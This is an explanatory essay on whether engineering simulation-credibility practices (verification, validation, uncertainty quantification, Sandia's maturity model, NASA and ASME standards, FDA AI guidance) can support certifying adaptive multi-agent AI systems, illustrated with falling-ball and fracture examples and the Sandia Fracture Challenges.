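# Can simulation credibility frameworks certify adaptive multi-agent AI systems?

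## Simulation credibility and adaptive multi-agent AI: the basic ideas

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) are the methods engineers use to decide how far to trust a computer simulation. They were developed for physical systems such as aircraft structures, reactor buildings and nuclear weapons, many of which are expensive to test and some of which are impossible to test. An adaptive multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages and change their behaviour in response to experience or to one another. Developers can test these systems in simulation too, and someone must then decide whether the results justify deploying them. *Certification* is a formal decision of this kind, in which an authority finds that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

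Governments are already making promises that depend on whether adaptive multi-agent AI systems can be certified. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that watch intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite that promise in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and ask how much confidence current test methods can justify.

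### The vocabulary, on a falling ball

The National Research Council, in *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), explains most of the terms with a bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower to hand is 60 metres high. So they turn to a model. The simplest one contains gravity and nothing else, and gives the fall time as

t = √(2h/g)

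where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the sake of the example the experimenters do not know g, only that it lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The fall time from 100 metres is the *quantity of interest*, the particular output on which the decision depends. Before anyone drops anything, the model puts it somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

*Verification* means checking that the computation correctly solves the stated mathematical model or meets its stated specification. That is easy in this example, because we can pick a value of g, run the program and compare its output with the formula. In most real cases nobody has the exact solution, so much of the work is estimating the numerical error. Verification doesn't compare the program with a real falling ball, so a program can solve the gravity-only equation perfectly and still be useless for predicting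 how a feather falls.

*Validation* means checking, against observations, how well the model represents the real system for a stated use. The experimenters first time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and use the timings to narrow down g. This step is calibration, which does not count as validation because a model tends to agree with the data it was fitted to. In *An Overview of the PTC 60 / V&V 10 Guide*, Schwer calls calibration perhaps the most misunderstood and most abused way of revising a model. To validate the model, the experimenters compare its prediction with the measured time for a drop from 60 metres, which they did not use in the fitting. In the worked example, the two agree closely.

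*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far a predicted quantity may be off, and from which sources. With five timings, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, ordinary least squares predicts the time of the 100-metre fall to within about 0.16 seconds at 95 per cent confidence. That figure covers only timing errors and uncertainty about g. It leaves out model discrepancy, the gap between model and reality that remains even with the best parameter values. Here the discrepancy is mostly air resistance, which has little effect on a bowling ball at these speeds but a considerable effect on a basketball. No one has observed a ball fall 100 metres from this tower, and the National Research Council concedes that even in this simple case, confidence in the longer prediction "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner".

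The remaining two terms concern what the prediction is for. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration, defines the *context of use* as the role and scope of a model in answering a specific question, and *credibility* as trust in the model's predictions based on all the available evidence. Calling a model "validated" therefore means little unless its use is named. For example, if the predicted time will trigger a camera as the ball lands, an error of 0.16 seconds is acceptable when the shutter stays open for a second, but the same model with the same evidence is not credible when the shutter opens for only a hundredth of a second.

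Engineers also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, as in Oberkampf and Giunta's *Perspective of Predictive Science in the NNSA Advanced Simulation and Computing Program* (2007). Aleatory uncertainty is variation treated as chance, which more knowledge would not remove, such as small differences in how the ball leaves the hand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing g, and more evidence could reduce it.

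The word "validation" is especially likely to mislead people who work in AI. In systems engineering, it means making sure that a finished system meets its users' needs, and the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from a conference of over 100 participants, adopts that sense. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers warns in its *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) that its own terms are "distinctly different" from those of systems engineering. A team could show that its agents do everything users want in a simulator that nobody has compared with the real world, and honestly report that the agents had passed validation in the systems engineering sense.

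### Where the practice came from

The basic scheme dates from at least 1979, when the Society for Computer Simulation drew a diagram separating the conceptual model, the computer program and reality. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) still reproduces the diagram, along with definitions the US Department of Defense published in 1994.

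Much of the later money and urgency came from nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground tests in 1992, began a programme in 1993 to maintain the stockpile without them, and added a large simulation effort in 1996. By 2007, according to Oberkampf and Giunta, the three weapons laboratories had spent roughly $7 billion on that effort. Simulation now had to help answer questions that full tests used to settle, so the laboratories needed a defensible account of when to trust its results.

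Aerospace engineers were working on the same problem, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide for fluid dynamics in 1998. In 2001 the mechanical engineers set up a committee to write a counterpart for solid structures. The committee started from what Schwer, its chair, calls the "naive idea" that the fluids guide would need only light changes. It took five years to produce thirty-odd pages, which the committee approved in July 2006. Some of the delay came from the pace of a new group of volunteers, but it is still a useful yardstick for how hard it was to adapt the practice, even between two fields with well-established differential equations.

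NASA's standard came out of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, as Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues recount in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. NASA released an interim version in December 2006 and the full version, which included a scale for grading credibility, in 2008. The current revision is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), for which the agency issued a handbook in February 2026 (NASA, 2026). NASA's chief engineer said the standard was needed because the agency increasingly relied on simulation where end-to-end tests were "difficult at best" (quoted in NASA, 2010).

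The National Research Council's 2012 report, requested by the Department of Energy and the Air Force's research office, examined the mathematical foundations of simulation credibility. Its committee considered only physics-based and engineering models but noted that much of the discussion applied more widely. How much more widely has remained an open question, and *Complex Systems Models and Their Applications* (Tsao, Trucano and colleagues, 2016) records a Sandia workshop on it. Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023) reported that mechanical engineers were developing standards for AI and machine learning. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, however, excludes standalone machine-learning models.

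Schwer sums up the whole practice by saying that "verification is the domain of mathematics and validation is the domain of physics." It is not obvious what should play the role of either mathematics or physics for a group of AI agents.

### Agents, and what "adaptive" covers

An *agent* is an AI model with memory, tools and a control loop that pursues a goal over many steps. A language model by itself turns one text into another. Once it has a search tool, a notebook and a program that keeps calling it until the task is finished, evaluators must assess its *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps, messages and tool calls in one run. Two runs might end in the same correct answer even though in one of them the agent opened a database it should not have.

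Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, offer a compact notation for what can change in such a system. They write it as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

Γ is the structure, meaning which agent passes work to which. For each agent i, ψᵢ is the underlying model, Cᵢ its context (the prompt plus the memory) and Wᵢ the tools it can call. After a task with trajectory τ and feedback r, an updating rule f produces the next version of the system:

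Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Every item in the bracket can change, and researchers have built systems that change each of them. Several examples come from the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). In Multi-Agent Evolve, one language model acts as proposer, solver and judge, and training on the results changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. AgentCourt doesn't change the weights. Its agents argue cases in simulated courtrooms and build up a memory of statutes, experience and precedents. NegotiationGym rewrites its agents' prompts based on past negotiations. Richard and colleagues point out that the set of tools an agent can call may also grow after deployment, beyond the certified configuration.

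A system can change even when its model's weights are frozen. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that keeps its memory between sessions is a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. A supplier could truthfully say that the model is the same one that passed the tests, even though the agent has changed.

Mutual adjustment among agents adds a further difficulty. The trajectory τ contains what all the agents did, so each agent's next memory depends on how its partners behaved as well as on its own behavior. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* likewise observes that when a method updates one agent at a time, the pressure to change still comes from the group. Other designs change the group directly. *CoEvolve* (2026) updates the pattern of collaboration together with the memories that support it, because changing only one leaves them mismatched.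 An agent tested with a scripted stand-in for its partner may therefore develop differently than it would have with the real partner.

An AI system can adapt without redesigning itself. Gao and colleagues describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration rather than the norm. Simpler forms of adaptation are probably more pressing for certification, since an ordinary product can have a persistent memory and a growing list of tools.

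### Three objects and two links

One of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues use is a military planning assistant. A coordinating agent receives a campaign objective and hands parts of the work to three others, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. It keeps its planning history from one session to the next and reorders its priorities as the situation changes. Suppose a test team runs this assistant through a simulated campaign before anyone relies on it. Three separate objects are now in play, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

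- The simulator is the software that stands in for terrain, weather, adversary and incoming reports.
- The agents under test are the coordinator and its three helpers. They are the actual software, running inside the simulator, and not a model of it.
- The deployed system is those agents some months later, with live data and accumulated memory, together with the staff officers who read their options and either overrule them or wave them through.

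Credibility is a property of a simulator for a given use, while certification concerns the deployed system. The US Department of Defense (2024) blurs this distinction a little in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which defines accreditation as the "official certification" that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulator can therefore be certified, but the certification covers only that purpose and does not extend to the agents later run in the simulator. The Pentagon's operational testers require a new accreditation for each new use (DOT&E, *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*).

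A good result in the simulated campaign supports a claim about the deployed assistant only if two links hold. The *environment link* holds if the simulated campaign resembles a real one in the respects that affect the result. The *behaviour link* holds if the agents act in deployment as they acted in the test. Pilot training depends on both links too. Engineers can show that a flight simulator reproduces an aircraft's handling very closely, but this does not show that a trainee who copes with an engine fire in the simulator will cope with one in the air.

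Credibility practices for physical simulations were designed for the environment link. The falling ball example needs only that link because the simulated ball is part of the model, so if the model matches reality, its prediction about the ball is also correct.

The behaviour link is reasonable to assume for a fixed program tested in a well-matched environment, because the program in the test is the same one that will run in the field. The assumption fails for the planning assistant because the version that goes into service has a different memory and perhaps different tools, and works among people who adjust to it. Chance variation adds to the problem. Each step feeds the next, so differences build up along the trajectory, and even identical starting inputs can lead to substantially different outcomes. A perfect simulator would solve none of these problems. Even with perfectly stable agents,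 the test would still be inadequate if the simulated adversary was nothing like the real one.

Richard and colleagues give the most direct account of the behaviour link. They extracted 240 documented testing practices from 26 official and advisory documents and found eight assumptions about the system under test, such as that its behaviour is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. The typical properties of agents weaken all eight. Richard and colleagues use the *assurance case*, a structured argument linking evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for its use, to show where the problem lies. Even when the claims are clear and the evidence is sound, the argument connecting them can fail because the system's behaviour in testing no longer represents its behaviour in the field. They mostly infer this from how agents work and what the testing methods assume, and they ran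 no experiments. Their sources are public and chiefly American, British and NATO, so classified or informal practice may be better than these documents suggest.

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes a similar argument from ordinary software engineering. Tests of a system's parts support a judgement about the whole when the system's behaviour is stable, can be specified and can be broken into parts, and when its environment is bounded. Open-ended trajectories strain all of these conditions. However, an agent system also contains plenty of conventional code, such as tool wrappers and output validators, and the classical assumptions remain valuable for those deterministic parts.

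## How a fracture prediction earns credibility

Whether a cracked metal plate will break under load is one of the easiest questions for establishing a simulation's credibility. Engineers know most of the equations, specimens are cheap, and anyone who doubts a prediction can test it by pulling a plate apart. Experts still get the answer wrong fairly often, so the example shows what each step of the process is for.

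### The crack and the formula

An ordinary strength calculation compares the stress in a part with the stress its metal can bear. This breaks down at a crack. In the elastic equations the stress rises without limit towards the crack's tip, so on that reasoning any load at all would split the plate. In the 1950s the engineer George Irwin proposed looking at the whole stress field around the tip instead. At a small distance r ahead of the tip the stress is roughly K/√(2πr), so a single number K, the *stress intensity*, describes how severe the field is. For a cracked plate

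K = Yσ√(πa)

where σ is the stress applied far from the crack, a is the crack's length and Y is a factor for the shape of the plate and crack. For a short crack at the edge of a wide plate, Y is 1.12. The plate breaks when K reaches the metal's *toughness*, which laboratories measure by pulling cracked samples apart:

K ≥ toughness

Take a stress of 200 megapascals (MPa) and a crack 5 millimetres long. With the length in metres,

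K = 1.12 × 200 × √(π × 0.005) ≈ 28 MPa√m

The odd unit comes from the square root of the length. If the toughness were exactly 35 in the same unit, the plate would hold, with K at 80 per cent of the limit. But toughness varies from one piece of metal to the next. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 4. Then K lies 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, and a normally distributed toughness falls that low about 4 per cent of the time. Roughly one plate in 24 would break. (All this assumes that somebody has measured the crack, whose length is often the shakiest number in the calculation.)

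The formula works only for simple shapes, and only while the metal's yielding is confined to a small zone around the crack's tip. Real parts have holes and corners, and many structural metals stretch and thin a good deal before they tear. For these, engineers use a finite element program, whose credibility must be established. The program divides the part into thousands or millions of small pieces and solves the equations of force and deformation over all of them together.

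### Checking the computation

Code verification comes first. The engineer runs the program on a problem with a known answer, such as the edge crack above. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern theory predicts for simple elements of uniform size around a crack tip.

| Element size | Computed K (MPa√m) | Error | Implied chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 26.47 | 1.60 | 1.7% |
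| 1 mm | 27.27 | 0.80 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 mm | 27.67 | 0.40 | 3.3% |
| Exact formula | 28.07 | 0 | 4.2% |

The error halves each time the elements halve in size. The engineer checks for that rate as much as for a small error, because a program that applies the load incorrectly might settle on 26 no matter how fine the mesh becomes.

Suppose the part has a hole near the crack, so that no formula covers it. Mesh refinement still gives an estimate of the numerical error. If the three computed values were the same as before, K would have risen by 0.80 at the first refinement and by 0.40 at the second. If the pattern continues, the next increases will be 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and so on, for a total of 0.40. The best estimate is therefore 27.67 + 0.40 = 28.07, and the value from the finest mesh is about 1.4 per cent too low. The engineer has found the right answer without a formula, provided the meshes are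 fine enough for the pattern to have set in.

The chance of failure, in the last column of the table, matters more than the error in K. On the coarsest mesh, K is less than 6 per cent too low, but the computed chance of failure is well under half its true value. The decision depends on the tail of a distribution, where small errors in K change the probability a lot.

### Calibration and the blind test

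The program also needs the metal's properties, which engineers calibrate on simple specimens. They stretch plain bars to find how the metal yields and hardens, and pull apart small notched blocks to find its toughness. Testing fewer specimens leaves these values more uncertain. If the mean toughness of 35 came from ten blocks, it is uncertain by about 4/√10, or 1.3. Raising the mean by 1.3 reduces the chance of failure from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and lowering it by 1.3 increases the chance to 8 per cent.

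Validation then needs a new specimen, and it is best done blind, with the analysts committing to their prediction before they see any result. An analyst chooses the element size, the rule for when metal fails, how the plate is held in the model, and much else. Even an honest analyst who knows the right answer will tend to stop adjusting these choices once the model produces it.

For the edge-cracked plate, solving the formula for stress turns the toughness distribution into a prediction of the breaking stress, with a mean of 249 MPa and a standard deviation of about 28. Test results will have a spread of their own, so the engineer needs a way to compare two distributions. A common choice is the *area metric*. For each stress x, let F(x) be the fraction of plates that the model predicts will have broken by then, and S(x) the fraction that actually had. These are the two cumulative distributions.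 The metric is the area between their curves:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

For example, four simulation runs, each with a different toughness drawn from the distribution, might give breaking stresses of 217, 240, 258 and 282 MPa, while four real plates break at 205, 228, 243 and 268 MPa. Each cumulative curve rises in four steps of one quarter. The gaps between matching steps are 12, 12, 15 and 14 MPa, so the area between the curves is a quarter of their sum, about 13 MPa.

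The result is in the same units as the predicted quantity, which makes it easy to use in the decision. One way to use it is to shift the predicted curve 13 MPa in each direction and report the range. At a working stress of 200 MPa, the model alone gives a 4 per cent chance of failure, and the shifted curves give a range of about 1 to 10 per cent. Whether that range is acceptable depends on the consequences of a plate breaking.

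The metric can give similar scores to dangerous and overcautious models. In the example, every real plate was weaker than its simulated counterpart, which is dangerous. If the real plates had instead had the predicted mean and only half the predicted spread, the model would have been merely too cautious, but the metric would have been nearly the same, at about 11 MPa. It therefore helps to look at the curves as well as the number. A single test also can't produce a score near zero. A plate that broke at exactly the predicted mean would still score about 23 MPa, because one result makes a single step and the prediction is a gradual slope. Four plates, or even forty, provide little evidence about an event with a probability of 4 per cent.

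### The Sandia Fracture Challenges

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run this kind of blind test on fracture experts. For each of its Fracture Challenges, it published calibration data and a drawing of an unfamiliar specimen, then gave volunteer teams several months to predict how the specimen would break, using any method they liked. The first three challenges were open to teams worldwide.

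| Issued | Metal | Specimen and loading | Teams | What the teams predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15-5 PH stainless steel | Flat plate with a blunt notch and three holes, pulled slowly | 13 | Crack route; force and notch opening at the first and second cracks |
| 2014 | Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy | Sheet with two notches and three holes, pulled at two speeds a factor of 1,000 apart | 14 | Crack route; peak force; force at set openings and openings after the peak |
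| 2016 | 3D-printed 316L stainless steel | Bar with through-holes and internal cavities, pulled | 21 | Force and displacement up to failure; strains on the surface; crack route |

In the 2012 results, the predictions varied much more than the specimens did. Nearly every team predicted the force at the first crack to within the experimental scatter, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the force hardly changes around that point. Only a few teams correctly predicted how far the notch would have opened. At the second crack, seven teams predicted the force correctly and one predicted the opening correctly. No team got everything right, and the two that came closest used quite different rules for when the metal fails.

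Small machining differences also affected how the specimens cracked. Across three laboratories, twelve specimens cracked along one route and four along another. On most specimens, the strip of metal between the notch and one of the holes was less than a tenth of a millimetre narrower than the drawing specified, which was enough to divert the crack. The three specimens whose proportions best matched the drawing all took the less common route, so a team that had modelled the drawing perfectly would have disagreed with most of the tests. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) points out that no team had allowed for the machining tolerances, even though these were printed on the drawings.

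None of the thirteen teams ran a mesh-refinement study on its prediction either. Refinement is harder here than for the elastic crack because, in many models of tearing, the damage gathers in a band one element wide, so a finer mesh can change the answer without improving it. Some teams therefore used the same element size for the calibration specimens and the challenge plate, hoping the errors would carry over to the plate.

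For the 2014 challenge, Sandia supplied a shear test, in which the metal slides apart instead of stretching, and measured every specimen. The predictions came closer to the experiments but still varied widely. Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge*, report that in the slow test the specimens reached peak forces of 19,410 to 19,870 newtons, while the teams predicted 19,320 to 24,231. The highest prediction was 23 per cent above the measured average. In the fast test, the largest overprediction was 64 per cent. The opening at which the crack suddenly ran was even harder to predict. In the slow test it was 2.5 to 3.4 millimetres, while the teams predicted 2.1 to 5.1. Ten of the fourteen teams correctly predicted the usual crack path at both speeds.

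Some of the errors had simple causes. Several teams' simulated plates were more than 10 per cent too stiff before any damage began, mostly because the models did not let the plate rotate freely around the pins that pulled it. Another team recorded the force at one point of the boundary instead of adding up the forces at all of them, and noticed only after the deadline that its submitted peak force was about a tenth of the correct value. The organisers' recommendation to use at least two independent prediction teams wherever lives depend on the answer seems modest given these results.

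The teams could also put upper and lower bounds on their predictions, but these bounds often missed the experimental outcome. The organisers looked at 84 predictions of force, of which 17 had a central value inside the measured range. Sixty-nine of the 84 came with bounds, and the organisers concluded that 77 per cent of those bounds missed. That figure looks too high, because their count of misses seems to include predictions whose central value was already inside the range. Taking out all 17 would lower it to 52 per cent, so even on this generous count, more than half of the expert teams' uncertainty ranges missed.

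### What improved, and what did not

The 2016 round is the best evidence of progress. All 21 predictions had the correct crack path and starting point. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2019) judge in *The third Sandia fracture challenge* that the teams generally predicted overall deformation and failure better than in earlier rounds. They credit more mature models and good practice adopted from those rounds.

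Sandia changed the metal, the shape and the calibration data each time, so the results should be compared with caution. The printed bars may also have been easier to predict in one respect. Their large designed holes concentrated the stress so strongly that the small pores left by printing hardly affected the overall response. All nineteen bars failed in the same way, whereas the crack could take two competing routes in the 2012 and 2014 specimens. Perfect agreement on the route is therefore weaker evidence of growing skill than it first appears.

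Only two of the 21 teams predicted a force-displacement curve that stayed within the experimental bounds. One was a Sandia group, which carefully calibrated its material model and made several statistical assessments of the uncertainties (Karlson, Alleman and colleagues, 2019, *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*). Many teams predicted local measurements less accurately than global ones. Their predicted surface strains tended to be too high early in the test and too low near failure. A model can evidently get the total force about right while getting the strain near the hole wrong, and a test that recorded only the total force would not reveal the error.

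Uncertainty estimates did not improve much. In 2016 the teams' bounds ranged from far too narrow to far too wide, and few teams used the detailed scans of pores and dimensions that Sandia had given them. This was partly because the teams were volunteers with a deadline, and a proper uncertainty analysis requires running the simulation many times, which is difficult when a single run uses millions of elements. But working engineers also face deadlines. Teams also made clerical errors and misread questions again.

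Shear also remained a weak point. *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a later round in which five teams, all from Sandia, predicted how fast a falling punch must travel to pierce an aluminium structure. The punch mostly sheared the metal, but the initial calibration tests had mostly stretched it, so the teams had to extrapolate beyond their data. The best first predictions were off by about 20 to 30 per cent, and every team underestimated the extent of the damage. One team later cut its error to 3 per cent, but it had already seen the first-round results, so that figure is closer to calibration than to a successful blind prediction.

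### What makes the process possible

Despite these failures, the challenges were valuable because when a prediction was wrong, people could usually find out why and fix the pin or order a shear test. Four features of the physical problem, which engineers rarely need to mention, made this possible.

The problem has governing equations. The same equations describe the balance of forces in a plate with three holes and in a plain bar, which is why a test on the bar is relevant to the plate. The equations also supply the known solutions for code verification and the rate at which errors should shrink. Engineers broadly agree on how metal stretches but have no agreed law for when a ductile metal starts to tear, and predictions get worse at that point. In 2014, half the teams predicted the forces up to the peak to within about 10 per cent of the measured range, but most of the teams that predicted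 a sudden crack along the right route overestimated how far the notch would open before the crack.

Fracture tests can be repeated on nominally identical specimens. The slow titanium tests gave peak forces within a band about 2 per cent wide, so the teams' predictions could be compared with a definite result that a second laboratory could confirm. Repeated tests also supply the observed distribution that the area metric requires. A difference between the 2012 plates nearly undermined this repeatability, but a micrometer and a microscope were enough to find it.

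Titanium does not behave differently because it is being tested. A sheet responds to a load in a laboratory grip as it would to the same load in an aircraft, and breaking one sheet has no effect on how the next one breaks. Sandia kept the analysts from learning the experimental results and delayed the experiments until it had issued the challenge, but it took these precautions only because people were involved.

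Finally, the law of fracture stays the same over time, so a bar tested in May is still good evidence about a plate tested in November. The condition of a metal can change. The steel of a reactor vessel, for example, becomes more brittle over the years as neutrons strike it. But engineers can measure and extrapolate this change, and many operators keep small samples of the same steel inside the vessel and take some out every few years to break them.

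## How credibility is graded, and how the grading was carried over to AI

Few people who approve a part have time to read all the mesh studies and test reports behind a fracture prediction, so engineers have devised schemes that condense the evidence into grades or set how much evidence a decision needs. Sandia, NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) each have one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later adapted part of the ASME scheme for AI models, and comparing the two shows how much of the practice carries over to AI.

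### Sandia's six scores

Sandia published its scheme, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, five years before its first Fracture Challenge. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, divide the work behind a simulation into six elements and grade each from 0 to 3. These are the two ends of the scale:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 |
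|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | A simple shape, chosen for convenience | The part as built, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | A model of unknown form, or one fitted entirely to data | Physics-based models throughout, with little calibration |
| Code verification | Little testing of the software | Convergence tests of every important algorithm against known solutions |
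| Solution verification | Numerical errors unknown or large | Small errors in every important output, and important runs reproduced independently |
| Model validation | Few comparisons with measurements, if any | Comparisons for every important output, in conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single-valued runs only | Thorough treatment of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, kept separate |

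Level 3 also requires an independent peer review of every element. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below, and a rater can give a partial score, such as 1.5 for a project that meets about half of the level 2 requirements. Oberkampf and colleagues want someone who knows each element in detail to grade it, and accept that this will sometimes be the project's own manager.

The result is six scores, listed in the order of the table. In one example, a project scores [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], and its managers separately decide that it needs [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. Each comparison then gets a colour, from green where the project meets the requirement to red for uncertainty quantification, where it falls three levels short.

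Neither validation nor uncertainty quantification may score more than two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements. Without this rule, a model could earn full marks for matching an experiment only because a large numerical error happened to cancel an error in the physics. The teams in the 2012 Fracture Challenge, which skipped mesh refinement, would probably have scored 0 for solution verification, so even a perfect match with experiment could have earned them no more than 2 for validation. The 2014 team that misreported its peak force would have had trouble reaching level 2 for solution verification, which requires someone with a degree of independence to check the inputs and outputs.

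Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against averaging the scores, which they compare to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. Because they expect managers to do it anyway, they suggest reporting the minimum and maximum beside the average. In their example, the 24 scores, six for each of four subsystems, have a minimum of 0, an average of 1.1 and a maximum of 2. The average alone would not show that three of the scores are 0.

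### NASA's chart and ASME's starting point

The current revision of NASA's standard, NASA-STD-7009B, uses a scale from 0 to 4. Raters grade the model's capability separately from the results of the particular analysis. According to Barna Szabó, a specialist in the finite element method, the recommended way to report the grades is a spider chart. Each factor has a spoke, with higher grades marked further out, and a neglected factor appears as a dent in the line joining the marks. The 2008 version of the standard had eight factors. Some resemble Sandia's elements, but others concern the people and the organisation, such as the analysts' qualifications and the model's record of past use.

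Under ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices, the rater starts from the decision the model will inform, stating the question and the model's context of use. The rater then judges *model influence*, which is how much the model counts relative to the other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Together these make up the *model risk*, and the effort to establish credibility should be in proportion to it.

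Suppose the cracked plate from the previous section is part of an aircraft. If the decision to fly rests on the calculation alone, the model's influence is high. If mechanics will also pull the plate to well above its working load before the flight, the influence is lower, because the test should catch a weak plate even when the model is wrong. The decision consequence doesn't change, because a plate that breaks in flight does as much damage either way.

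V&V 40 then lists thirteen factors, including the numerical error from dividing the part into elements and the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use. The team chooses how rigorously to treat each factor and writes a case that the evidence is sufficient for that use, but doesn't assign an overall grade.

### What the grades leave out

A project can earn high grades and still make inaccurate predictions. Oberkampf and colleagues stress this because users of their scheme commonly think a rising score means improving accuracy. In their example, a project first analyses a component using a single value for each input, then runs several simulations with different strengths for the welded joints. Its score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1. The accuracy of its predictions has not changed, but the decision maker now knows that weld strength has a large effect.

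Szabó considers this gap a serious fault in the standards. In May 2026 he argued on his company's website that the ASME and NASA standards establish *credibility*, by which he means evidence that a team carried out the right activities, but that decision makers need *reliability*, meaning predictions with a known error in the quantity that matters to them. One of his examples is a marine helicopter damaged in a war zone. The commanding officer can destroy it or have a pilot fly it 250 miles to a repair facility. To decide, the officer needs to know the probability of a catastrophic failure on the way, which a spider chart does not provide.

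The cracked plate example gives him some support. The plate's chance of failure was estimated at about 1 to 10 per cent. A team could reach that range through careful work and earn good grades, but the range would still be too wide for anyone who needs to know that the chance is below 2 per cent.

The main reply to Szabó's criticism is that the grades were never meant to estimate error. In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) give the Sandia scheme two goals, to communicate what a simulation can do and to help plan further work. The grades suit the second goal well, because a manager who sees that validation is lagging can order more experiments without an error estimate. Oberkampf and colleagues also treat the scores as only one of many inputs to a decision, including the system's predicted performance.

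The reply is less convincing because the grades have not worked well as communication. By 2012 Sandia had revised its scheme twice, and Hills and colleagues report continuing concerns that assessments were significantly inconsistent with one another and appeared to lack impact. If two groups apply the levels differently, a reader can't tell whether a 2 from one is better than a 1.5 from the other.

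Szabó also has a commercial interest. His company, Engineering Software Research and Development, sells simulation software, and he wants organisations to make software suppliers demonstrate that they meet technical criteria for reliable results. He adds that older finite element programs "were not designed with reliability in mind". This doesn't make his distinction wrong, and the Sandia researchers who devised the scheme draw much the same one. But many problems don't meet the mathematical requirements of his remedy. Estimating a numerical error his way requires a unique exact solution and a series of computations that converge on it, as the three meshes did for the edge crack. Even then, he trusts the model only within the range of conditions that its calibration covers.

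### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA already recognised V&V 40 for medical devices when it turned to AI in drug development. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January of that year, covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It does not cover models that help discover drugs or that only speed up internal paperwork. The agency recommends seven steps to the company, or *sponsor*, that wants to use such a model:

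1. Define the question of interest, which is the specific question or decision that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use, including whether other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk from model influence and decision consequence.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, preferably in early discussion with the FDA.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
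7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical cases. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for observation for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to estimate each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that low-risk participants can go home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

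Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials. An AI system would use images to check how full every vial is. Wrongly filled vials can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch before releasing it. Because of this second check, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

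The vial system deserves its lower rating only for errors that the sample can catch. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 vials, of which 10 are underfilled at random, and the manufacturer measures 20. The chance that the sample includes an underfilled vial is about 2 per cent. Sampling would expose a filling machine that had drifted out of adjustment, but for scattered faults the AI system is practically the only check, so its influence is high. A rater therefore needs to know which kind of error the second check is supposed to catch before giving any credit for it.

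Both cases stop at step 3. The FDA explains that the appropriate evidence depends on details that a hypothetical case can't capture. That is reasonable, but the sponsor of Drug A learns that a high-risk model needs more stringent acceptance criteria without seeing an example of one.

The process ends in a judgement of whether the model is adequate, which Sandia's scores do not provide. If the model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can assess it more rigorously, develop it with more data, or change the modelling approach. The sponsor can also bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence, add controls, or revise or abandon the proposed use. Several of these options make the decision safer without improving the model. For example, the sponsor of Drug A could have a doctor review everyone the model selects to be sent home.

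### What the FDA took from the physics standard

The FDA explains in footnote 13 that it took the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk (steps 1 to 3) from V&V 40, which ASME wrote for physics-based models. The evidence that the FDA suggests for step 4 is largely new.

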